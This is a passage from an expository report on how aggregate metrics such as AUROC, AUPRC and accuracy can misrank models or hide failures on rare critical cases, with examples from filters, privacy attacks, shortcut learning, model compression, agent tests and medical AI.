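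Whether AUROC has picked the wrong model depends on k. Dyrland and colleagues describe the standard method, which is to draw parallel lines across the plot with a slope of

(1 − prevalence) / (k × prevalence)

and choose the model whose curve touches the highest line. For the filter, B at a false positive rate of 0.1% is the best choice when a missed danger is between about 14 and 3,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 14, it is better to raise no alarms at all. Above 3,500, A at a rate of 10% is better, because its 28 extra catches are worth the 99,000 extra false alarms. Balanced accuracy, with its k of 9,999, would also choose A if each model used its best threshold, by 94% to 85%.

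Only one threshold is ever in use, so averaging over all of them includes many that don't matter. In 2009, the statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection, that averaging over thresholds amounts to averaging over values of k with weights that depend on the shape of each model's own curve. Comparing two models by AUROC therefore applies a different standard to each. In the filter example, the range from 10% to 100% false positives makes up 90% of both models' averages. Lowering the threshold across that range makes sense only if a miss is as bad as 450,000 false alarms for A, or 45,000 for B.

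These problems don't arise if one model's ROC curve is above the other's everywhere. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves*, proved that a model which dominates in ROC space also dominates when precision is plotted against recall. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) shows that the best F1 the dominant model can reach by moving its threshold is also at least as high as the other model's. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls dominance the only objective ranking of ROC curves. Plotting both models' ROC curves and looking for a crossing is therefore a quick first check.

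Even when two models' curves never cross, F1 and accuracy at thresholds that developers have already fixed can disagree with the curves. More importantly, in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, Sameni (2025) warns that a model can dominate on the full test set and still do worse on particular subgroups, so curves that never cross don't rule out a hidden reversal. Pooling subgroups can also mislead, as the eight-case AUROC example showed.

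### Should AUPRC replace AUROC for rare classes?

Many researchers recommend AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, whenever positives are rare:

AUPRC = ∫ precision d(recall), from 0 to 1.

In practice, an evaluator calculates AUPRC by lowering the threshold until the model just catches each real positive in turn, recording the precision each time, and averaging those values. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, but on AUPRC it scores the prevalence, which is 0.0001 for the filter. For this filter, AUPRC ranks B first, 0.046 to 0.010.

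Davis and Goadrich argued that precision-recall curves are more informative when one class is much larger than the other, and noted that an algorithm that optimizes AUROC may not optimize AUPRC. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8. The first was good at the top of its ranking and the second was poor there. At one threshold, the second caught 500 of 1,000 positives and raised 160 false alarms among 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives it raised 1,600, and its precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but its ROC curve stayed the same. AUPRC was higher for the first classifier in both settings.

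AUROC and AUPRC also ranked programs differently on real data. Several programs search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. On a worm genome with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the best AUROC (0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the best AUPRC (0.106, compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro). A biologist who can test only the top few candidates would probably want MiRFinder.

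Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, think this literature blames the wrong thing. Precision follows from a point on the ROC curve once the prevalence is known:

precision = recall / [recall + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)/prevalence].

Precision falls as positives become rarer, even if the classifier separates the classes just as well. In Richardson and colleagues' simulations, AUROC stayed constant as positives became rarer, while AUPRC changed drastically, and no simple correction for prevalence fixed that. AUPRC is therefore a poor way to compare results from datasets with different prevalences.

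Richardson and colleagues accept that AUROC could not separate Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers. They attribute this to the classifiers' ROC curves crossing, and recommend a partial AUROC that stops at a false positive rate chosen for the application, such as 10%. For the filter, a partial AUROC up to 10% does rank B first. But a 10% cap still allows 100,000 false alarms per million messages, so a real filter would need a much lower cap.

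Their defence of AUROC also assumes that the extra negatives are as hard to rank as the old ones. Often they aren't. In a second experiment, the same researchers used data on which parts of an antibody bind to its target, and added negatives that scored below every positive. AUROC rose towards 1 and AUPRC didn't change. If the filter received nine million more messages that both models ranked below every dangerous one, A's AUROC would rise to 0.995 and B's to 0.988, although neither model would catch any more dangerous messages. A developer who sees two figures near 0.99 may well conclude that the choice between the models hardly matters. So the old complaint that AUROC looks too good on rare classes is partly right, even if rarity itself isn't the cause.

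### How the two areas weight mistakes

The most thorough attack on the advice is McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They rewrote both areas as averages over the scores t that a model gives to real positives:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / firing rate(t)].

FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and the firing rate is the share of all cases that score above t. The firing rate is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes false alarms there count for more. Everything else in the two formulas is the same for every model on a given test set.

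They then asked how much each area improves when a model corrects its smallest possible mistake, a positive ranked just below a negative. The gain in AUROC is the same wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but the gain in AUPRC depends on the pair's position. In the filter example, swapping the top two messages would add 0.005 to AUPRC. Swapping the messages in places 1,000 and 1,001, where the lower message is the 50th positive from the top, would add 0.0000005, about 10,000 times less.

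The theorem that a correction higher in the ranking always adds more to AUPRC is slightly too strong. Suppose nine cases are ranked, from the top, as four negatives, three positives, one negative and one positive. Swapping the fourth and fifth cases corrects the upper mistake and raises one positive's precision from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Swapping the eighth and ninth corrects the lower mistake and raises another positive's precision from 4/9 to 4/8, a gain of 0.056. The theorem is correct if precision never rises on the way down the ranking. This is roughly true of a decent model, so the practical conclusion still holds.

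A third theorem concerns two groups of cases, one with many positives and one with few, where the model's scores are accurate probabilities in the group with few. As positives in that group become rarer, the single correction that most improves AUPRC becomes almost certain to lie within the group with many. This is a worry for safety-critical slices. If a disease is common in old patients and rare but deadly in young ones, a developer who tunes a model by AUPRC will mostly improve it for the old patients.

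McDermott and colleagues compared AUROC and AUPRC on artificial data in which 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. In one experiment, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 different ways at each step and kept the result with the best overall score. Both groups improved when they selected by AUROC, but when they selected by AUPRC, the group with more positives improved and the other group's AUROC fell.

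The evidence from real data is weaker. It comes from many models trained on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law school and hospital records, each split by sex and by race. Where the groups had similar prevalences, the results were mixed. AUPRC's tilt towards the group with more positives grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905), but that correlation is based on eight comparisons. The theorem and the simulation show that the bias can happen, and the real datasets suggest that it is mild unless prevalences differ a lot.

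They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under imbalance. They found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who compared the curves rather than the areas under them.

They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and also when misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening. They reserve AUPRC for cases where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups isn't an issue, such as choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. The filter example supports the general idea. Only AUPRC ranks the better model higher when k is 1,000, and only AUROC does when k is 10,000, although the dangerous messages are equally rare in both cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical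 decisions* (2024) also warns against confusing class imbalance with the consequences of errors. But AUROC is a crude measure even for screening, since 90% of its weight falls on false positive rates above 10%, which are too high for many screening programmes.

*VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying rare cases, repeats the old advice and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on methods that predict missing connections in networks, found that AUROC and AUPRC often ranked methods differently when negatives outnumbered positives ten to one, and it recommends AUPRC. The difference in rankings shows that the choice of metric matters, but not which metric is right. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both metrics for uses where false alarms must stay under control. It instead measures the highest recall a model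 can reach while the share of its alarms that are false stays below a set limit. AUPRC also has a statistical drawback, because estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare (*Resolving power*, 2023).

### How often do metrics pick the wrong model?

Dyrland and colleagues generated a million pairs of hypothetical classifiers, each pair with the same prevalence and a random set of benefits and harms for right and wrong answers. They measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the classifier that did less good. Accuracy misranked 8.7% of pairs, and precision, F1, MCC and balanced accuracy all misranked more. Scoring the classifiers by a rough estimate of the benefits and harms, with typical errors of a tenth of the full range, misranked only 4%.

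These rates probably don't carry over to safety-critical cases. The simulation drew prevalence evenly between 0 and 1, so only about 2% of pairs involved a class rarer than 1%. It also treated both kinds of error alike on average, which is when accuracy does best. The more useful result is that a rough guess at the harms beat every standard metric in the test.

Headline metrics can misrank models even when no class is rare. In an invented example from the same paper, a factory sorts components into two equally common types. One classifier scores higher on accuracy (75% to 62%), precision, recall, F1 and MCC, but it loses 3.5 units of money per component while the other earns 3.5. The first classifier does worse because it makes slightly more of the most expensive mistake, which is putting a short-lived component into a device that needs a long-lived one.

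Research on privacy attacks offers real comparisons. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An attacker who can identify a few people with near certainty does real damage, while one who is right 60% of the time about everybody can prove little about anyone. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argued for judging attacks by their recall at a very low false positive rate. They re-ran earlier attacks on the same image classifiers, including these on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs:

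| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Watson and colleagues | 59.1% | 1.3% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |

The attack with the lowest balanced accuracy has the highest recall. Balanced accuracy and recall at 0.1% rank 15 of the 21 pairs of attacks in opposite orders. If confident identification is the harm that matters, these 15 are masked reversals. They arise because balanced accuracy also counts correct recognition of records that were not in the training data. The simplest attack, by Yeom and colleagues, was good at this, which raised its average but threatened nobody's privacy.

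The two measures sometimes agree on the best attack, though. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, beat all seven others on both, with a balanced accuracy of 63.8% and a recall of 8.4%. But average scores continued to misrank attacks after researchers knew about the problem. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) presents an attack with a higher AUROC than LiRA in every setting tested. LiRA still had better recall at low false positive rates when the attacker could train more than 32 auxiliary models, while the newer attack was better on both measures with 16 or fewer. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack of its kind at extremely low false positive rates.

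### Recall at a fixed low false positive rate

The measure that Carlini and colleagues used suits many safety problems, because people often know in advance how many false alarms they can handle. If reviewers can check 1,000 false alarms per million messages, the cap is a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the better filter catches more at that rate. Carlini and colleagues prefer this measure to precision because it doesn't depend on prevalence, which an evaluator often doesn't know.

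The application must determine the cap, because changing it can reverse the ranking. B is still the better filter with a cap of 5%, but A is better with a cap of 10%. Either model may also do well at a single point by chance. Carlini and colleagues recommend also publishing the whole ROC curve, on logarithmic axes that spread out the region of very low false positive rates. On linear axes, false positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the plot's width.

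Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 93% of B's alarms are false, and reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. A developer could instead cap the share of alarms that are false, as *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* does, rather than the false positive rate, but would then need to know how common critical cases are in actual use.

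## In controlled experiments, do models that improve on average get worse on rare cases?

Waymo's school-bus incidents show that a reversal hidden by an average score is hard to establish in the field, where nobody has properly counted the rare situations. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing about a model and count its errors on each group of cases before and after. Such experiments have found clear reversals, but mostly under particular conditions, such as a strong shortcut in the training data.

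### Larger models and the rarest group

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) trained image models of increasing size on two datasets where a shortcut usually gives the right answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the models classify whether a person has blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, so a model can do well by recognising gender. In Waterbirds, the models distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water.

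Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of right answer and shortcut. The smallest groups are blond men, at about 0.9% of the training images, and waterbirds on land, at about 1.2%. The researchers recorded the worst-group error, the highest error rate among the four groups. Other papers report worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the worst-group error.

To protect the small groups, the researchers reweighted the training data so that all four groups counted equally. Larger models still had lower average error and higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and more than 60% for networks large enough to classify every training image correctly. On Waterbirds, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while every model that fitted all the training images had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

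Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A large model can get every training photograph right either by relying on gender and memorising the few blond men as exceptions, or by relying on hair and memorising every photograph where the hair is hard to make out. If blond men are rare and gender is easier to see than hair colour, relying on gender takes less memorising, and training tends to find the solution that takes the least. But memorising particular blond men doesn't help the model classify new ones. A small model can't memorise much, so when training gives the rare groups more weight, it has to learn to use hair colour.

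They proved a version of this for a simple linear model, where the squared size of the weights, ‖w‖², measures how much the model has memorised. With constants c₁, c₂ and c₃,

using the shortcut: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ × (number of exceptions to the shortcut)

using the real feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ × (number of training cases).

Among all the solutions that fit the training data, training picks the one with the smallest weights. When exceptions are rare enough, that solution relies on the shortcut. Reweighting the groups makes no difference, because a large model of this kind reaches the same solution whatever weight each group carries. In simulations, the effect disappeared when the groups were equally large or when noise replaced the shortcut, and larger models then did better on the worst group too.

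The theory suggests fixing this by removing images from the larger groups until all four are the same size. This keeps only 3.4% of CelebA, but it worked better than reweighting.

| CelebA model | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training on all images | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Small, reweighted training | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, trained on equal groups | 11.1% | 15.1% |

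The first and last rows show a masked reversal, although getting someone's hair colour wrong is harmless. If the test photographs have the same mix of cases as the training set, 10,000 of them include about 85 blond men. The model trained on equal groups makes about 650 more errors in total but at least 30 fewer on blond men. It is therefore the better choice if an error on a blond man is more than about 23 times as bad as any other error, and perhaps even if the ratio is lower.

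Size alone did not cause the reversal. With ordinary training, the worst-group error on CelebA was above 50% for both small and large models. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that, with such training, worst-group error fell or stayed the same as models grew. Larger pre-trained models, which are first trained on other data, did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and of MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Most models are now pre-trained, so the 2020 result is weak evidence that a larger current model will do worse on rare cases. It is better evidence that a fix for rare cases may work on a small model and fail on a large one.

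### A search for cases on which better models do worse

Sagawa and colleagues knew in advance which groups to check, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for them. Their paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, reports the chest X-ray research that MIT's article described.

They began with a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line. When many models are trained on the same sources, such as four collections of X-rays, the models that score higher on new cases from those sources usually also score higher on cases from a hospital outside the training data. The two scores lie close to a rising line when plotted against each other. Many researchers took this to mean that models rarely rely on shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

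Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that the line was hiding cases with the opposite trend. They used an algorithm called OODSelect to look for them (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning from an unfamiliar source).

1. Train a large and varied population of models on the same data. The study used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with different architectures, starting weights and training settings.
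2. Measure each model's accuracy on new cases from the familiar sources.
3. Record whether each model is right or wrong on each case from the new source.
4. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S cases on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy on the familiar sources.
5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The algorithm therefore gives each case a weight s between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

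correlation(accuracy on familiar sources, weighted accuracy on the new source) + λ × (S − Σs)².

The second term, with strength λ, pushes the weights to add up to S. Before calculating correlations, the researchers apply a probit transform to the accuracies, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. They use 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results and 20% for the final figures.

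A correlation of −0.3 or lower counted as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset that met this standard in each dataset, with the correlations from the paper's appendix. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so matters most to someone choosing between them.

| Dataset and task | Cases from new source | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
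|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormality | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon hospital 5, tumours | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon hospital 4, tumours | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
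| Terra Incognita, wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-rays show the most striking reversal. The paper's main figure gives a correlation of 0.86 on all the X-rays and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The appendix gives −0.46 instead of −0.60, but the difference hardly matters because the correlation was −0.95 or lower for subsets of 5,000 to 40,000 X-rays. PACS and Camelyon's hospital 5 are less convincing because their rank correlations are positive at these sizes, so the apparent reversal probably comes from a few outlying models.

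In the clinic example, a large ordinary slice hid a small critical one, but here the hidden part is most of the dataset. The overall correlation can be so positive only if models differ much more on the other 16,433 X-rays than on the 55,000, so fewer than a quarter of the cases determine the ranking.

The researchers tested several possible explanations for the reversal. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, so taking a smaller sample doesn't cause a reversal. The cases that models got wrong most often gave correlations near zero and rarely a clear reversal, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it either. The subset wasn't made up mainly of one class, since the share of X-rays with no abnormality was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%). The reversal on X-rays also held, though more weakly, when the search used one family of architectures and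 the final test used another. Wrong labels could still explain part of the reversal, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer when the label is wrong, and that answer is scored as an error.

The main limitation is still that searching for reversals can't show how common they are in groups of cases a doctor might define in advance. The final check tested new models on the same cases, so nobody knows which new patients would belong to the subset. A correlation also gives only the direction of a trend, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how many more patients a model that is better on average would misdiagnose.

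The evidence for the reported link to pleural conditions is fairly weak. "Pleural Other", one of the labels for such conditions, applied to 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of all the X-rays. With so small a difference, models that are better on average could still be better across all the patients with that label.

They also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, without training them on these tasks. On the selected subsets, their correlations stayed positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models are robust, since they may already have seen these public datasets. But the result does suggest that the subsets reflect how one population of models learned from particular data and may not be hard for better models in general.

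### Compression can move errors without moving the score

Developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run. They may prune it by setting some of its weights to zero, or quantize it by storing the weights with fewer bits. If accuracy barely changes, they usually treat the compressed version as a replacement for the original.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues tested this in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) using ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and looked for classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

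| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit quantization | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantization | 76.46% | 119 |

The test used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear in the last column by chance. The counts of 58 and 68 are therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but 372 is far more than chance would produce. Some of the affected classes did better than average, but the losses were typically much larger than the gains.

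The pruned networks did worse overall as well as on the damaged classes, so the average did not hide a reversal. The danger is that an overall loss of 1.7 points looks acceptable for removing 70% of the weights, even though some classes lost far more.

Some of the apparent losses from pruning are on photographs that have no single right answer. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 photographs, half of which were chosen because pruned and original networks tended to disagree on them. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of these disputed photographs and 9% of the others. Among the disputed photographs, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

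When a language model is compressed, the answers it newly gets right can nearly offset those it newly gets wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with compressed versions. Across six quantization methods and seven sets of questions, accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

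Dutta and colleagues explain why so many wrong answers become right by looking at the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Compression adds a little noise, which is enough to change an answer with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the largest Llama model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 changes landed on the right option, it would gain 18. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

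Flips were more common on harder questions. With the same 4-bit method, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier set about everyday physical situations. If the dangerous cases in an application are also hard, their answers will probably flip more often. But Dutta and colleagues didn't measure harm, and they describe flips only as a warning that two models behave differently. A developer would still need to look at which answers flipped. In longer conversations graded by GPT-4, quantized versions of the largest Llama model scored about 5% lower than the original. The differences for smaller models were mostly within the noise of GPT-4's grading.

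Later studies disagree on whether compression hurts rare cases most, so it is not a safe general rule. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) lists earlier findings of losses on rare examples, knowledge-heavy tasks, long texts and languages with less training data. By contrast, *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters were tested on factual questions under eleven compression methods. The models lost a larger share of their accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about rare ones.

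The compression method also matters. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that quantization preserves broad exam knowledge fairly well, but structured sparsity, a form of pruning, reduces it substantially. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 8-bit versions were safe on every medical test, while some 4-bit versions degraded badly. The model that lost the least accuracy at 4 bits was also the least safe. This is a good reason to test safety again after compression. It isn't by itself a masked reversal, because the model that lost the least accuracy wasn't necessarily the most accurate.

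### When an update breaks one part of an agent

An agent uses a language model to carry out tasks and ordinary software to check and route what the model does. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) deliberately broke parts of that software in an agent that takes food and drink orders. The intact agent passed all 238 test cases, which were divided into slices that each check one component. Six of the faults had fairly local effects.

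| Fault | Cases in slice | Fall in slice pass rate (points) | Fall in overall pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for out-of-scope requests rejects nothing | 11 | 36.4 | 1.7 |
| Signals about the user's intent are blank | 20 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Escalation never happens | 16 | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| Defence scan lets everything through | 19 | 63.2 | 5.0 |
| Rewriting of requests does nothing | 15 | 80.0 | 5.9 |
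| Requests are not split into sub-goals | 11 | 90.9 | 5.9 |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls partly result from the experiment's design, because they wrote each slice to test the component they then broke. The small overall falls, which they present as the real discovery, follow largely from the sizes of the slices. The broken defence scan failed 12 of its 19 cases, which is 5.0% of all 238 cases. When they repeated the experiment for a second restaurant with only 16 test cases, the overall falls were between 6 and 38 points.

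These tests also give the same result every time, so a team that expects a perfect score would notice even a 1.7-point drop. Small drops are easy to miss when scores vary from run to run, as they do when the tests involve the language model.

The researchers chose not to damage the agent's safety code, but a seventh fault still affected it. When they disabled the component that matches a customer's words to menu items, all six checks for blocked allergens failed. The overall pass rate also fell by 26.5 points, so this fault would have been obvious from the aggregate score.

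The paper also describes a real update that went wrong. The agent had sometimes placed orders that customers hadn't confirmed. After a batch of fixes, it failed to place confirmed orders in about half of the rounds during the affected period. The overall score from an automated judge barely moved, and the developers found the fault only through exhaustive human review. Testing by slice would not have caught it at the time either, because the relevant slice contained no cases.

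The broken agent scored lower overall with each of these injected faults. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) found faults that left the overall score slightly higher. Yadav removed one tool from a customer-service agent, such as the one for cancelling airline reservations. Every task that needed the tool and had previously passed then failed, three in the airline tests and six in the retail tests. Yet total passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 in the airline tests and from 20 to 21 out of 48 in the retail tests.

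The rises were almost certainly noise, since a missing tool can hardly help with other tasks. The airline loss was also less solid than it looked. When Yadav ran the seven affected airline tasks three more times each, the original agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task, and the damaged agent passed none. What the experiment does show is that chance variation can outweigh the complete loss of a function. Yadav gives a simple upper limit:

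largest fall in the overall pass rate that a fault can cause = b / N,

where N is the number of tests and b is the number that the fault can affect and that the original agent passed. For the missing airline tool, this is 3/50, or 6 points. Yadav had decided beforehand to report only falls of more than 10 points, so the overall score could not have revealed this fault except by luck. The limit was 10 points or less for four of the five airline faults he could trace to particular tests. It applies just as well to the clinic, where model B catches 90 emergencies. An update that made it miss all of them would lower its accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

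The overall score is sometimes a better warning than the score on a slice. When Yadav made the retail agent hand every customer over to a person, the overall pass rate fell by 17 points, although no test was specifically about handovers. The fault had spread through the agent's behaviour, and only the full set of tests detected it.

### How often is the better model better everywhere?

The accuracy-on-the-line results are the best evidence against expecting reversals everywhere. In all seven full test sets that Salaudeen and colleagues used, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new sources was between 0.80 and 0.99. Large random subsets kept roughly the same correlation. The model with the higher overall accuracy will therefore probably also be better on a critical slice that has no particular connection with a shortcut.

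These correlations are less reassuring when two models are close. They cover everything from old, weak networks to modern ones, and such a wide range of quality makes the linear relationship look stronger. The rank correlations on the same full sets were lower, between 0.48 and 0.90. For the wild animals, the rank correlation was 0.60, which means that roughly three in ten pairs of models switch order between the familiar and the new source, if the accuracies follow a bell curve. A switch is more likely between two leading models than between a good model and a bad one.

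*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that datasets with a strong line are unsuitable for testing whether models rely on shortcuts. According to the paper, a test can measure that reliance only if the shortcut stops working in the new data, in which case a strong line should not appear. This is a fair criticism of the datasets as tests of robustness, but the line can still be relevant to a buyer, whose own data may resemble those datasets more than it resembles a test designed to make shortcuts fail.

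Leaderboards, which rank models across many datasets, are also fairly stable when the scoring formula changes. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) studied TabArena, which compares 27 models on 51 tabular datasets. The models come out in nearly the same order under average rank, win rate and Elo (a rating based on pairwise wins, as in chess), so the ranking is probably not an artifact of the formula.

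But even when the order is stable, the leader may not be the best model on a given dataset. Tschalzev and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical model that placed sixth on every dataset could come first under Elo and average rank. RealMLP, which led the leaderboard when TabArena was first published, was among the best on only two datasets. Nine of the 27 models were each the sole best choice on at least one dataset.

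Failing on whole datasets lowers these same averages sharply. A hypothetical model that came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest missed the top ten under four of the five main measures. A leader on TabArena is therefore unlikely to do very badly on many whole datasets, because the averages weight every dataset equally, however small. They don't weight the slices within a dataset this way.

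## What has testing of medical AI found on the most dangerous cases?

Doctors already sort conditions by how urgently they need treatment, so it is fairly easy to say which errors do the most harm. Salaudeen and colleagues compared hundreds of chest X-ray models. Most medical studies, however, test a single system, so they can find a hidden failure but not a masked reversal.

### Systems that recognise the treatment

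A label such as "hip fracture" covers several injuries that look different and carry different risks. If a test set includes only the broad label, nobody can see that a model does badly on one of those injuries. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification.

One of their examples was a model with an almost perfect AUROC of 0.994 for hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those in one location (cervical fractures) and 90.0% of the subtle ones. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but accounted for about 7 of the 12 misses.

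The overall score of the collapsed-lung detector described earlier hid two failures on patients without a chest drain. The detector did badly on these patients, which a radiologist discovered by looking through the cases it had missed. Its alarms were also less reliable for them, with a precision of 60% compared with 90%.

Chest drains also explained an earlier finding that collapsed-lung detectors perform differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points out that the proportion of patients with drains differs by sex, and reports that balancing the data for drains left no statistically significant gap between men and women. An evaluator who checked only the results by sex would have found a real gap but probably missed its cause.

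Researchers still use the drain as a standard test case, for example in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026). The underlying problem also affects newer models that combine images and text. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that their performance can collapse on particular diagnoses. It also warns that software extracted the labels in one popular X-ray collection from radiologists' reports, and that some "positive" images were taken after treatment. Recall figures from that collection may therefore be unreliable.

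A similar problem affects the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic that calculates a risk score for each patient every 20 minutes. An alert is useful mainly if it arrives before doctors notice the problem themselves. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore looked at when doctors first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test during 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays.

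| Predictions counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the last row, the model's precision is 5%, about what the hospital would get by picking patients at random, since 4.9% of them had sepsis. The aggregate score hides this failure, which occurs in a period of time rather than a group of patients. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria, so even the usual practice of counting only predictions made before that point includes many that came too late to help.

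Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data encode the doctors' own suspicion of sepsis, according to a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review. If she is right, the model has the same fault as the X-ray detector, because both pick up signs that somebody has already acted.

Some of the fall may come from the method, though. Each patient's overall score was the highest one the model gave before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave them many more chances to get a high score. Kamran and colleagues ran further analyses to adjust for the model having less data at the earlier cut-off. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in hospitals with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. That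 could be true even if the Michigan result is right, because an alert may still speed up treatment in a hospital where doctors react more slowly.

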